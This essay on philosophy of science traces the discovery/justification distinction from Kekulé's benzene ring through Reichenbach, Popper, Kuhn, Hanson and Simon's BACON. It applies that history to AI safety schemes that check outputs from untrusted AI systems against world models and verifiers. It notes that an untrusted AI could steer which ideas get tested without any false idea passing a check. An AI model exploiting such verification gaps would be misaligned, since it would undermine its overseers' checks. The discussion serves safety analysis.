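# The context of discovery, the context of justification, and the generation-verification split in AI safety

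## Finding an answer and checking it: the two distinctions and the question

The context of discovery and the context of justification are terms from the philosophy of science, usually associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. The context of discovery is the process by which someone comes to propose an idea, hypothesis or model. The context of justification is the assessment of whether evidence and argument support the idea, whatever its origin. Computer scientists make a similar distinction between generation, which is producing a candidate answer, proof, plan or model, and verification, which is deciding whether a given candidate meets a stated criterion.

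Some AI safety researchers want to apply this distinction by letting a powerful, untrusted AI system produce an output and acting on it only after a trusted procedure has checked it. How much safety this provides depends on what the procedure can check.

### Kekulé's ring

A benzene molecule has six carbon atoms and six hydrogen atoms. By 1860 chemists had a theory of structure, in which a carbon atom forms four bonds and a hydrogen atom one, and they wanted to know how benzene's twelve atoms were bonded together. In a speech in Berlin in 1890, the German chemist August Kekulé described how he had found the answer. He had been making no progress on a textbook in his rooms in Ghent, so he turned his chair to the fire and dozed. He saw atoms moving in long, snakelike lines, and one of the snakes seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if benzene's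 carbon atoms formed a ring.

All of that belongs to the context of discovery, and none of it is a reason to believe that benzene is a ring. The reasons came from the laboratory. As the historian of chemistry Alan Rocke explains in *It Began with a Daydream* (2015), chemists had no trouble thinking up possible structures, since the bonding rules allow more than 200 arrangements of six carbons and six hydrogens, but it was hard to defend one of them. They did it by counting isomers, distinct compounds with the same atoms in different arrangements. By 1864 it was clear that replacing one of benzene's hydrogens with a given atom or group produces only one compound. Replacing two hydrogens generally turned out to produce three.

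A symmetrical ring of six carbons gives these numbers. All six positions are alike, so replacing any one hydrogen gives the same compound. Two replacements can only be side by side, separated by one carbon, or opposite each other. In the open chain that followed from an 1858 paper by the Scottish chemist Archibald Couper, hydrogens at the ends are in a different position from those in the middle. Replacing one hydrogen in that chain should yield two compounds, but chemists found only one.

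If the daydream about the snake happened, it was probably early in 1862. At that time chemists thought they could distinguish two isomers of benzene, and they believed in a related compound with only five carbons. Rocke judges that the ring hypothesis could not have survived while those findings were accepted. Research in 1863 and 1864 showed that they were mistaken. Within about two years the accepted evidence went from excluding the ring to favouring it, although the idea's origin, whatever it was, had not changed.

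Mike Sutton reports in Chemistry World that some historians find Kekulé's account of dreaming of a snake unconvincing and would share the credit more widely. The chemist Klaus Hafner (1979), in *August Kekule*, doubts that a dream alone led to the discovery and credits decades of labour. Rocke is inclined to believe Kekulé, but admits that nobody can document a private mental event. The chemistry doesn't depend on whether the dream happened. Even if Kekulé had made up the whole story for his Berlin audience, there would still be three ways to place two chlorine atoms on the ring. Kekulé seems to have seen this himself, since in the same speech he urged his listeners to let the waking intellect examine their dreams before they published them.

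The distinction between the two contexts separates two questions that anyone can ask at any point, how someone came to think of an idea and whether there is good reason to think it true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the common reading does not assume that somebody first develops a theory fully and then validates it. Kekulé was still working out his idea while he tested it, years after the dream in 1862. His first paper on benzene, in January 1865, was oddly hesitant. In April he told a friend that his laboratory was collecting facts to prove or disprove the theory, and the full argument came out only in 1866.

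### The factors of 8051

Generation and verification are easiest to see in arithmetic. Around 1960 a high-school mathematics contest gave its entrants five minutes to factor the number 8051. One of them was Carl Pomerance, who went on to invent one of the main methods for factoring large numbers. As Pomerance (1996) tells it in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, the plodding method was to try one divisor after another up to the square root, which is about 90. Somebody who tries only primes, in order, succeeds at the twenty-third, which is 83. There is also a trick. The number 8051 is 8100 − 49, which is 90² − 7², and a difference of two squares always splits:

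90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97

Pomerance suspected that there was a trick, spent a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem.

Finding the factors took a search or an insight, but checking them takes the same single multiplication whether the answer came from the trick, from twenty-three divisions or from a lucky guess. Pomerance concludes that in practice, when a factoring method reports a factor, its user can check the factor directly and manage well without a theorem that the method works in general.

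A check is only as good as its criterion, though. One multiplication shows that 83 and 97 are factors of 8051. If the contest requires prime factors, someone must also show that 83 and 97 have no smaller factors of their own, and a claim that something does not exist is harder to check. For example, no pair of numbers can serve as proof that 8053 is prime. The method taught in school is to divide it by all 24 primes below its square root and find that each division leaves a remainder. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's website, raises the general question of how you know whether you have looked hard enough. For some problems, mathematicians can avoid this difficulty with a certificate, which takes a great deal of computation to produce and very little to check. Such certificates exist for the primality of large numbers, and sometimes for the claim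 that a problem has no solution. They matter for AI safety because "this system will never cause that kind of harm", like "this number has no factors", is a claim that something does not exist.

Checking an answer can also take as much work as finding one, or more. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives examples across the range. A Sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking somebody else's sum. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits the general population would take years. He thinks that many scientific hypotheses are likewise quicker to propose than to test. Benzene is an example, since by Kekulé's account its structure came to him one evening by the fire, while testing it took years of work in several laboratories. Wei also points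 out that people can make checking easier by preparing in advance. An answer key, for instance, makes it trivial to mark an entry in a mathematics contest.

So the philosophers' distinction differs from the computer scientists'. The contexts of discovery and justification concern which questions bear on an idea's standing, whereas generation and verification concern how much work it takes to find an answer compared with checking it, which varies by problem. Checking the 900-digit sum takes at least as much work as doing it, yet who did it has no bearing on whether it is correct.

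Both distinctions matter to anyone who wants to use answers from an untrusted source. If an idea's origin is irrelevant to its merit, it is legitimate to ignore who produced it, and if checking the idea is easy, doing so is also practical. When checking is too hard, people rely on the producer's record instead, as when a patient accepts a doctor's word about a diet rather than running a ten-year trial. This is sensible if the doctor is honest, but it doesn't help when the source's honesty is in doubt.

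### Two kinds of checking

The word "checking" covers two activities, and they can establish very different things.

A formal check tests mechanically whether a conclusion follows from stated premises. Examples are multiplying 83 by 97 and going through a proof line by line to see that each step obeys the rules. *The Mathematician at the Wall*, a chapter on the limits of verification, explains that checking a fully written-out proof always ends in a yes or a no after finitely many steps. An empirical test compares a model's predictions with observations, and can refute the model but not prove it.

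Kekulé's argument contains two kinds of claim. The first is that if benzene is a symmetrical ring of six carbon atoms, then replacing two of its hydrogen atoms gives three possible compounds. A reader can check this formally by drawing a hexagon. The second is that benzene is in fact such a ring, which drawing can't settle because it is a claim about the liquid itself.

Counting compounds in the laboratory did not quite settle benzene's structure either. A rival structure, championed by Albert Ladenburg, appeared in 1869, with the carbons at the six corners of a triangular prism. The corners are all alike, so a single replacement gives one compound. Two corners can share an edge of a triangle, share an upright edge, or lie diagonally across a side, so a double replacement gives three. The ring gives the same numbers, so the count that ruled out Couper's chain could not decide between the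 ring and the prism. According to the Science Museum's *Model of space formulae for Benzene*, the prism rivalled the ring for a time but failed because it could not explain the properties of some compounds with two replacements.

Kekulé's ring also had a problem. Its single and double bonds alternated, so two substituents on neighbouring carbons could have either a single or a double bond between them. That implied two slightly different versions of the compound, but chemists found only one. In 1872 Kekulé suggested that the bonds rapidly change places, and in the 1930s chemists used quantum mechanics to reinterpret the structure. By then, they had spent decades building a dye and drug industry on a model that had passed its important tests but was wrong in a detail.

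Refutation is also uncertain, because when a prediction fails, the error may be in the measurement rather than the hypothesis. The observations available in 1862 would have refuted the ring, but they were wrong.

### The question

Guaranteed safe AI is the name that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give to a family of approaches that seek quantitative guarantees of an AI system's safety. The approaches have three parts:

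- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier is the component that establishes that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification relative to the world model.

In the simplest version, the verifier supplies a formal proof. Dalrymple and colleagues turn the old philosophical point about origins into an engineering rule. They are explicitly agnostic about how the AI system was produced, and they would accept one that nobody can interpret, as long as it passes the check.

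The verifier's proof holds only "relative to the world model". Suppose that an AI system designs the braking controller for a car. The specification requires that the car never hit a pedestrian. The world model describes how cars and pedestrians move, and it assumes that nobody on foot goes faster than two metres a second. The verifier proves that the controller complies. If a child then runs into the road at four metres a second, the proof is still valid, but it does not guarantee that the car will avoid the child, because it assumes that pedestrians never move that fast.

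Checking the proof again would not have caught this, because the pedestrians' top speed is a premise. Somebody would have had to measure pedestrians, and empirical tests like that have limits. Dalrymple and colleagues describe those limits for direct tests of AI systems. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below one in a million miles. But if other motorists learn to drive more aggressively around such cars, the conditions have changed and the figure may no longer hold. They offer this as a reason to want more than testing, but it applies equally to any tests that support a world model.

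Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that people must be able to trust that the world model is correct, and say that ideally a person should be able to interpret and understand it. In the pedestrian example, it hardly matters who built the model, because the assumption takes up one line and anyone can check it by timing people at a crossing. A model of an economy or an ecosystem may contain more assumptions than anybody has time to read, and its worst fault may be an omission, which reading the model would not reveal. They think that people may be unable to write sufficiently accurate models of such systems by hand, so a machine would have to learn or write them. The premises of the proof would then come from an AI system that may be no more trustworthy than the one being examined.

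In this arrangement, answers are checked against the world model, which can itself be wrong. What would show that the model is right? Can people find out by examining the model itself, as chemists did with the benzene ring, or must they trust whoever built it?

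## 1840 to 1959: discovery is separated from testing

### Bacon, Newton and Huygens

Kekulé's daydream is no evidence about benzene, but in other cases the way people reach a claim may be evidence for it. In the seventeenth century, many scientists and philosophers thought that the strongest support for a claim was a good method of discovering it. Francis Bacon, the English philosopher, told investigators in his *Novum Organum* (1620) to collect observations and experiments in tables, evaluate the tables, and refine the first results with further experiments. He thought that anyone who did this properly would learn the general properties of matter and could rely on the result because of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such methods as having "probative force", meaning that the steps that produce a claim also validate it. Isaac Newton didn't promise absolute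 certainty, but he too held that propositions drawn from the phenomena were more secure than propositions supported by testing their consequences.

The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens took the opposite view. He thought investigators establish a hypothesis by comparing its consequences with what they observe, which leaves them free to arrive at it in any way they like.

The philosopher Larry Laudan calls the two camps generators and consequentialists. In his account, which Aufrecht (2010) summarises in *Values in Science*, the generators lost partly because the two camps had different kinds of discovery in mind. It is easy to imagine a rule for finding the law that all gases expand when heated: heat several gases, write down the volumes and generalise. It is much harder to imagine a rule for finding the theory that a gas consists of tiny particles in motion, because a table of volumes and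 temperatures includes no observations of particles.

The other reason is that the generators wanted certainty, which testing could not provide. However many tests a theory passes, some theory that nobody has thought of might make the same predictions. This objection counted heavily against Huygens's approach until philosophers accepted that the generators' methods were fallible too. The problem remains, as the rivalry between Kekulé's ring and Ladenburg's prism shows.

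### Whewell's happy thought

William Whewell, a Cambridge polymath, divided discovery into three steps in *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840). The first is what he called a happy thought. The second is colligation, in which the investigator binds a set of facts together under a general conception, and the third is verification.

Kepler's work on the orbit of Mars is an example. Kepler had a long list of the planet's measured positions, and the happy thought was that its path might be an ellipse. Colligation was the work of making that idea precise and fitting it to the observations. For Whewell this means going back and forth, because the investigator sharpens both the conception and the facts. For verification, the ellipse had to account for the positions on the list and predict new ones. Whewell also wanted what he called consilience, in which an idea turns out to cover facts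 beyond those it was meant to explain. Newton's law of gravitation did this when it covered the orbits of planets, the fall of bodies on earth and the tides.

Whewell thought that no rule could produce the happy thought. A list of positions doesn't contain an ellipse, so Kepler had to supply the idea himself, and Whewell believed that only a genius could do that. He thought an accident could set off an idea, but only in someone whose mind was ready for it, and he compared such an accident to "the spark which discharges a gun already loaded and pointed".

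He claims that there are no maxims "which inevitably lead to discovery". Because he says "inevitably", a rule that often leads to a good idea, or that narrows the search, would not contradict him. The American philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson and the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon later looked for weaker rules of this kind.

Whewell also departed in part from Huygens's view. He required that the investigator be able to infer the finished idea from the data before testing it, so a properly done colligation already counts in the idea's favour. In his scheme, the way Kepler worked out the ellipse bears on whether it is correct, regardless of how the idea first occurred to him.

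### Reichenbach's two contexts

Almost a century later, Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher teaching in exile in Istanbul, gave the distinction its present names. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) observes that real thinking is vague and skips steps, so a theory of knowledge can't be logically complete and also describe what goes on in a scientist's head. He therefore leaves the actual thinking to psychology and studies a "rational reconstruction" of it, a term he took from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. A rational reconstruction is a chain of justifiable steps that leads from the same starting point to the same conclusion.

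Mathematicians seldom present a theorem in the way they found it, and Reichenbach introduces the terms "context of discovery" and "context of justification" to mark that difference. A published proof comes close to what he calls a "rational reconstruction" of the mathematician's thinking. Richardson (2006) explains that Reichenbach wanted to separate the theory of knowledge from psychology, which was a pressing issue for philosophers at the time.

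The reconstruction and the psychologist's account deal with the same stretch of thought, so the two contexts are not successive periods. A biographer may describe Kekulé's evening by the fire while a logician sets out which of the facts known that evening supported a ring structure.

Reichenbach also thought that a theory can have support before anyone tests it. He argued that Einstein's theory of gravitation was a great discovery even before astronomers confirmed it, because the known facts already pointed to it and Einstein was the one who saw this. The theory already had some probability, and confirmation raised it. A clairvoyant's forecast, by contrast, has no connection with known facts, so it can come true only by chance.

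Reichenbach compares this kind of support to drawing a smooth curve through points on a graph. Many smooth curves fit the same points, but they hardly differ between the points, so the choice among them doesn't matter much there. Far beyond the last point they may diverge widely, and he says that the observations alone can't justify a prediction that far out. On his account, Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight was a point between known points. Einstein started from the principle that a gravitational field is equivalent to an accelerated motion, which tied together a much larger body of observations. If he had merely adjusted Newton's law to fit the irregular motion of Mercury, Reichenbach says, the same prediction would have lain far beyond the known points.

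The distinction applies to mathematics too. Reichenbach's example is the construction of a triangle from three given quantities. Suppose the triangle must have a perimeter of 12, an area of 6 and one side of 5. A mathematician may arrive at sides of 3, 4 and 5 by algebra, by trial or from what Reichenbach calls a feeling of geometrical harmony, but whether the answer is correct depends only on the three given quantities. One side is 5, the sides add up to 12, and since 3² + 4² = 5², the triangle has a right angle and an area of ½ × 3 × 4 = 6.

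Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that even the usual philosophical reading of Reichenbach is wrong. Reichenbach gives the philosopher two separate tasks, writing the reconstruction and judging whether its reasoning is valid, and he introduces the two contexts while he is still explaining the first task. He also requires the reconstruction to stay faithful to the original thinking, so it will contain any gap that was in the scientist's argument. Aufrecht concludes that the context of justification is itself mainly a description, which the philosopher then evaluates separately.

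The opening pages of the book support her. Near the end, however, Reichenbach returns to the two contexts to defend his theory of induction, and says he is concerned only with a relation between theory and facts, "independent of the man who found the theory". This claim is about how well the facts support a theory, and it is the one that matters to anyone who wants to use an idea from a source they don't trust.

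### Popper's asymmetry

The Austrian philosopher Karl Popper had already made a similar distinction in a book published in German in 1934 and in English in 1959. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) writes that scientists put forward theories and test them, and that the act of conceiving a theory seems to him "neither to call for logical analysis nor to be susceptible of it".

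This sentence contains two claims, which Popper defends differently. The first is that conceiving a theory doesn't call for logical analysis, because logic deals with questions such as whether a statement is testable or contradicts another statement. Nobody can ask those questions until somebody has formulated the statement, and the answers don't depend on how it came to mind. The second claim, that logical analysis of discovery is impossible, is much bolder. Popper supports it with little more than his opinion that every discovery contains an irrational element and Einstein's remark that only intuition leads to the highest laws. He also says that his other arguments don't depend on this claim, so his account of testing could stay as it was even if Hanson or Simon did find a logic of discovery.

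That account rests on an asymmetry, which he sets out in the book's opening chapter, *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*. However many white swans people have seen, they can't conclude that all swans are white, but a single black swan shows that not all are. In logical form, where T is a theory and p is a prediction that follows from it:

- If T, then p. But p is false. Therefore T is false. (valid)
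- If T, then p. And p is true. Therefore T is true. (invalid)

The asymmetry comes from the number of cases that a universal law covers. The claim that 8053 is prime is also universal, but a finite number of divisions can prove it. A law about all swans covers birds that nobody has seen and birds that haven't hatched yet, so no one can check every case.

Popper concludes that a theory belongs to empirical science only if observation could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" meets this requirement, but "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" does not, because it is true whatever the weather. He says scientists should test a theory by deriving predictions from it, preferably ones that contradict current theory, and comparing them with experimental results. He calls a theory that survives severe tests "corroborated", meaning only that nobody has yet found a reason to discard it.

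Popper and Reichenbach disagree sharply about what passing a test shows about a theory. Reichenbach thinks it makes the theory more probable. Popper denies this, because the inference needs a principle of induction, roughly that what has held so far will probably go on holding. If people know that principle from experience, they must have used induction to learn it, so they need a further principle to justify the first, and so on without end. Reichenbach answers in 1938 that induction is a wager. Nobody can show that it will work, but if any method of predicting the future works, induction will, so it is the best bet available. The disagreement matters to anyone who has to act on a theory. An engineer who relies on a well-tested model of a bridge wants to know that the bridge will probably stand, and this doesn't follow from the model being "corroborated" in Popper's sense.

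Refutation is less final than the swan suggests. Popper acknowledges that scientists derive predictions from a theory with the help of other statements that they already accept. If A stands for those other statements, then a failed prediction shows only that T and A are not both true:

- If T and A, then p. But p is false. Therefore T is false or A is false.

A defender of the theory can always blame A, question the experiment or change a definition, and Popper admits that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced". He answers with rules of method, the highest of which is that no other rule may protect a statement from refutation. This rule is hard to apply. A chemist in 1862 who kept the benzene ring and blamed the laboratory results would have seemed to be dodging a refutation, even though he would have been right about the results. He could have answered the charge by pointing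 out that other chemists could test his complaint.

Popper doesn't claim that logic dictates these rules. He calls them conventions and compares them to the rules of chess.

### Kuhn's objection

If people choose the rules for assessing theories, they can choose differently at different times, and the American historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historicist Theories of Scientific Rationality* calls the book the original manifesto of historicist philosophy of science, which bases its account of science on the historical record.

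Kuhn uses gravity as one example of how the standard for a good explanation can change. Many seventeenth-century scientists thought that motion should ultimately be explained by bodies pushing one another, and Huygens found the idea of attraction across empty space absurd. By the middle of the eighteenth century, although Newton's law was the same, most physicists accepted attraction as a basic property of matter and no longer asked what did the pushing. Kuhn objects that if standards of assessment have a history, philosophers can't leave discovery to historians and study justification themselves as a matter of timeless logic.

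Many philosophers in the 1960s and 1970s decided that Kuhn had failed to understand the distinction between discovery and justification. The German philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene took up the matter in *Context of Discovery Versus Context of Justification and Thomas Kuhn* (2006), building on a 1987 paper in which he had separated the different claims that people make under that name. Aufrecht lists seven of these claims. Several concern how work is divided between philosophy and other subjects, or what counts as internal to science. The three most relevant here are that discovery and justification are successive processes, that discovery is a subject for empirical research and justification a subject for logic, and that describing how people came to hold a claim differs from evaluating it.

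The claim about successive processes fails without Kuhn's help, since scientists, like Kekulé, go on revising their ideas while they test them.

Kuhn's objection defeats the claim about empirical and logical study. If physicists in 1690 and 1750 judged the same law by different standards, logic alone can't explain their verdicts, and we need the historical record to find out what the standards were. Popper had already conceded part of this point when he compared his rules to those of chess. Aufrecht reports that Hoyningen-Huene concluded that Kuhn challenged this empirical-logical version of the distinction.

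Description and evaluation are still distinct. A historian can establish exactly which standard Huygens applied to gravity without settling whether it was a good one. Kuhn's own argument depends on this distinction, since he has to describe past standards without endorsing all of them. Aufrecht finds that Kuhn accepted the distinction between "is" and "ought", and also the one between a scientist's thought processes and the justification of the result.

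A physicist who says that Newton's law has good support is applying a standard, whereas a historian can report that the physicist applies it without agreeing. The physicist is therefore doing more than describing our present standards, even if, as a determined historicist might argue, every evaluation uses the standards of some period. This doesn't explain where good standards come from. *The Kuhnian mode of HPS*, a paper on the use of history in the philosophy of science, argues at length that historical facts can prompt a norm without justifying it, but says little about what does justify it. Evaluation therefore remains a separate activity despite Kuhn's objection, but we can no longer be sure that its standards will never change.

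### When an idea's origin matters

None of this yet shows that an idea's origin is irrelevant to its support, even if discovery and testing are successive processes. If a witness had been drinking before she saw an accident, the drinking would still be relevant to her testimony.

The distinction between description and evaluation provides part of the case for separating discovery from testing. Inferring "it has no support" from "Kekulé dreamed it" requires a standard by which dreams count against ideas. But a good standard might take some facts about an idea's origin into account. Aufrecht notes that Hoyningen-Huene leaves open whether evaluating a discovery requires historical information.

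To get the rest of the way, one has to add Reichenbach's claim that support is a relation between theory and facts. In terms of probability, if H is a hypothesis, E is the evidence for it and O is everything about where it came from, then origin is irrelevant when

P(H | E, O) = P(H | E)

The equation means that someone who already has the evidence learns nothing more about the hypothesis from its origin. It holds when E is a complete proof, for example when someone has checked the proposed factors of 8051 by multiplying them.

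O can make a large difference when there is little evidence. Reichenbach gives the example of an astronomer who proposes a new theory of how the universe evolved. People hesitate to trust it, he says, because earlier theories of that kind have turned out badly. He is talking about the record of a type of theory, but the same reasoning applies to the record of whoever proposes it, such as the doctor with the untested diet. Such a record substitutes for direct evidence, and it matters less as that evidence accumulates.

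A theory's origin can also matter when there is plenty of evidence, if the author saw the evidence first. Some polynomial of degree nine or lower will always fit ten measurements taken at ten different times. Someone who has the measurements can therefore find a formula that matches them all perfectly, and the match is no reason to trust its prediction for an eleventh. If she had written down the same formula before anybody took the measurements, the match would be very impressive, even though the formula and the data would be the same. Whewell's demand that a theory foretell new phenomena guards against this kind of fitting.

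A follower of Reichenbach could reply that the history is unnecessary. A ninth-degree curve that swings wildly between the points is a bad candidate whoever drew it, because a much smoother one would fit nearly as well, and anyone can see that from the graph. This reply works for ten points on a page, but less well for a theory so complicated that nobody can tell how much room its author had to adjust it. Whoever judges such a theory must either find out what the author knew or take new measurements that the author could not have known about. New measurements don't depend on the author's account of how they arrived at the theory, so they are the better choice if the author may be dishonest, as people have to assume with an untrusted AI system.

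## 1958 to 1992: Hanson and Simon look for a logic of discovery

Popper gave little argument for his claim that conceiving a theory has no logic, but by the 1960s most philosophers of science agreed with him. In *The Idea of a Logic of Discovery*, Hanson (1965) asks whether there is such a logic and remarks that "the approved answer" seems to be no, citing Popper. Hanson had been arguing otherwise since *Patterns of Discovery* (1958). If he was right, some ways of arriving at a hypothesis are better than others, and a hypothesis reached in a good way has something in its favour before anyone tests it.

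### Hanson's schema

Hanson separated reasons for accepting a hypothesis from reasons for proposing it. Counting isomers gave chemists a reason to accept the benzene ring. Hanson thought that scientists also have reasons for suggesting one kind of hypothesis rather than another in the first place, and that these reasons follow a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the pattern from a paper he published in 1960. It has three steps:

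1. Someone meets surprising phenomena p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on.
2. The phenomena would not be surprising if a hypothesis of type H were true, because they would follow from it as a matter of course and it would explain them.
3. Therefore there is good reason to elaborate a hypothesis of type H.

Hanson's main example was Kepler's work on Mars. Kepler's best circular orbit missed some of the positions measured by the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Brahe's measurements were too accurate to be off by that much. The misses would be no surprise if Mars followed a closed curve somewhat narrower than a circle, so Kepler had good reason to work on curves of that type. Hanson speaks of a type because Kepler did not yet have a particular curve. Kepler spent a long time on an egg shape, which is also narrower than a circle, before he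 settled on the ellipse.

Popper described scientists as starting with a theory and deducing predictions from it, whereas Hanson described Kepler as reasoning back from the positions of Mars to a theory. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described this kind of inference decades earlier, calling it abduction or retroduction, and he too admired Kepler's work on Mars as an example.

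The schema resembles the invalid inference in Popper's asymmetry, from a true prediction to a true theory. Hanson has nearly the same premises but draws a much weaker conclusion, that the theory is worth working on. He also requires p to be surprising, and a little probability theory shows why this matters. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | p) = P(p | H) × P(H) / P(p)

If p follows from H as a matter of course, P(p | H) is 1, so learning p multiplies the probability of H by 1/P(p). If p had a probability of one in twenty, H becomes twenty times as probable. If everyone expected p anyway, P(p) is close to 1 and the probability of H barely rises.

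### Too many hypotheses

One objection to the schema is that many hypotheses fit it. The positions of Mars that Brahe recorded would be a matter of course if a spirit steered the planet through exactly those positions, or if the planet followed a circular orbit with enough smaller circles added to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces this objection to the American philosopher Gilbert Harman, who raised it in 1965.

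Bayes' rule shows how serious this is, because observing p multiplies the probability of every hypothesis from which p follows by the same factor, 1/P(p). Suppose that the narrowed curve starts with a probability of one in a hundred and the spirit with one in a million. A surprise that multiplies both by twenty raises them to one in five and one in fifty thousand, so the curve is still ten thousand times as probable as the spirit. The schema therefore does not supply astronomers' reason for preferring the curve. Harman's remedy was to compare the rival explanations and infer the best one, which requires standards of comparison, such as simplicity.

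Larry Laudan objected in 1980 that the schema doesn't explain how anyone thinks of H. The hypothesis already appears in the second step, so anyone following the steps must already have thought of it. Kekulé could not have noticed that a ring would explain the behaviour of benzene until he had thought of a ring. Hanson's talk of types partly answers this objection. Kepler could consider "some curve narrower than a circle" before he thought of the ellipse, which narrowed his search, but someone still has to think of the type.

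Another objection is that Hanson's account of Kepler is inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia, citing a 1985 paper by Andrew Lugg, reports wide agreement on this. Kepler tried the orbits he did partly because he believed that a force from the sun drives the planets round, not on the basis of Brahe's positions alone. For a time he also used an ellipse only to simplify calculations about the egg-shaped orbit he then believed in, so he had the right curve on paper well before he proposed it as the orbit. Hanson's schema might still describe good reasoning, but the Kepler case, which he offered as evidence that scientists reason this way, is now weak support for that claim.

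Some researchers doubt that it is rational to be persuaded by such an inference. The psychologist Derek Koehler, whom the encyclopedia cites, reviewed experiments in 1991 and found that people become more confident in a hypothesis when asked to explain how it could be true. Hanson's second step involves much the same exercise, so it may make people more confident in a hypothesis than the evidence warrants.

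### Pursuit

Popper and Hanson were partly talking about different things. Popper's denial concerned conceiving an idea, while Hanson's third step concerns an idea that somebody already has, at least in outline, but has not yet tested. Philosophers came to treat this as a separate stage between proposal and acceptance, in which people judge whether an idea is worth developing. Laudan called it the context of pursuit. The benzene ring was at this stage in April 1865, when Kekulé was still testing it.

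Pursuit has its own standards, because it can be sensible to work on a hypothesis that is probably false. Suppose that a machine has stopped. An engineer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the fault is in the gearbox, which takes 100 hours to examine, and a 5 per cent chance that it is a loose cable, which takes one hour. She will stop when she finds the fault. If she begins with the gearbox, the two checks take on average

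100 + 0.40 × 1 = 100.4 hours

If she begins with the cable, they take

1 + 0.95 × 100 = 96 hours

So she should check the cable first, even though she believes it is probably fine. Peirce similarly thought that an unlikely scientific hypothesis may deserve to be tested first if it is very easy to test.

Part of the dispute about discovery is over what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some writers use "discovery" only for generating ideas, while others use it for both generating and pursuing them. Hanson's account is better understood as a first, rather lax rule for deciding which ideas to pursue. It does not provide a logic for generating them.

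The need to decide which ideas to pursue also complicates the plan of letting an untrusted source propose answers and a trusted procedure check them. Proposed factors of a number are so quick to check that nobody needs to choose among them. But when each test takes years, somebody has to choose which proposals to test, largely by how plausible they look. A source that is good at producing plausible ideas can influence that choice even if no false idea passes a test.

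### Simon separates patterns from predictions

Herbert Simon had been helping to write computer programs that solve puzzles and prove theorems since the 1950s, and he thought that scientific discovery was the same kind of problem solving. *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* (Simon, 1977; first published in 1973) replies to Popper by separating the task of finding a pattern in existing data from the task of showing that the pattern will continue in new data. The problem of induction, which Popper and Reichenbach disagreed about, affects the second task, but the first can be done without solving it.

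Simon uses sequences of letters to make the point. Take the sequence

A B M C D M E F M G H M

Every third letter is M, and the others run through the alphabet. If the thirteenth letter turns out to be Q rather than I, anyone who predicted an I was wrong, but this description of the first twelve is still correct.

Some ways of finding such a pattern are much better than others. Suppose a searcher knows that the letters come in groups of three, and that each letter either repeats one of the three letters before it or is the next in the alphabet after one of them. That leaves six possible rules for each place in the group, and 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 for the whole group. A searcher who tests complete rules one by one may have to try all 216, while one who settles each place in turn needs at most 6 + 6 + 6 = 18 tries. For Simon, a theory of discovery can provide reasons of this sort to prefer one procedure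 for finding patterns over another, without guaranteeing that either will succeed.

The separation has a drawback, since a pattern in old data may be an accident. Simon answers that a law should be a parsimonious description, meaning one shorter than the data it summarises. A ninth-degree polynomial fitted to ten measurements fails this standard because it needs ten coefficients. But a short description can also be an accident, and Simon does not show that short descriptions are more likely to hold in future, a question he had deliberately set aside.

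In *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981) describe how such a search works. The simplest method is to generate candidates and test each one, which rarely works if the candidates come at random. Heuristic search is usually better. It produces new candidates by changing ones it has already tried, using rules of thumb to pick promising changes. A program can find only the candidates its rules allow it to express, which make up its hypothesis space. In the letter example this space has 216 members, and neither searcher can find a rule outside it, such as that the letters spell out a message in code.

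Simon and colleagues also compare scientists with ordinary problem solvers. Experts in a familiar field recognise a problem and calculate the answer, while novices lack the experts' methods and have to try things and backtrack. Nobody has such methods yet at the frontier of a science, so the most celebrated scientists have to work like novices, which Simon and colleagues find ironic. Because scientists at the frontier work this way, they expected crude, general rules to be enough for some famous discoveries.

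### BACON and Kepler's third law

They tested the idea with BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley began and named after Francis Bacon. BACON takes a table of data and looks for a combination of its columns that has the same value in every row. Three of its rules are enough for the planets:

- If a term has the same value in every row, propose that as a law.
- If two terms rise together, divide one by the other.
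- If one term rises as another falls, multiply them.

The table shows four of the six planets whose data Simon and colleagues gave to BACON.4, the fourth version of the program. D is the planet's distance from the sun, with the earth's distance as 1, and P is the time it takes to go round the sun, in days. The program calculated the last three columns, which are multiplied here by 1,000 or 1,000,000 to make them readable.

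| Planet | D | P | D/P × 1,000 | D²/P × 1,000 | D³/P² × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 88.0 | 4.401 | 1.704 | 7.50 |
| Venus | 0.722 | 224.2 | 3.222 | 2.328 | 7.50 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 365.3 | 2.738 | 2.738 | 7.50 |
| Jupiter | 5.209 | 4,340.5 | 1.200 | 6.250 | 7.50 |

Neither D nor P is constant. BACON sorts the planets by distance and finds that P rises with D, so it forms the ratio D/P. This falls from 4.401 for Mercury to 1.200 for Jupiter. Since D/P falls as D rises, BACON multiplies the two and gets D²/P, which is not constant either, because it rises from 1.704 to 6.250. But D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON multiplies those:

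D²/P × D/P = D³/P²

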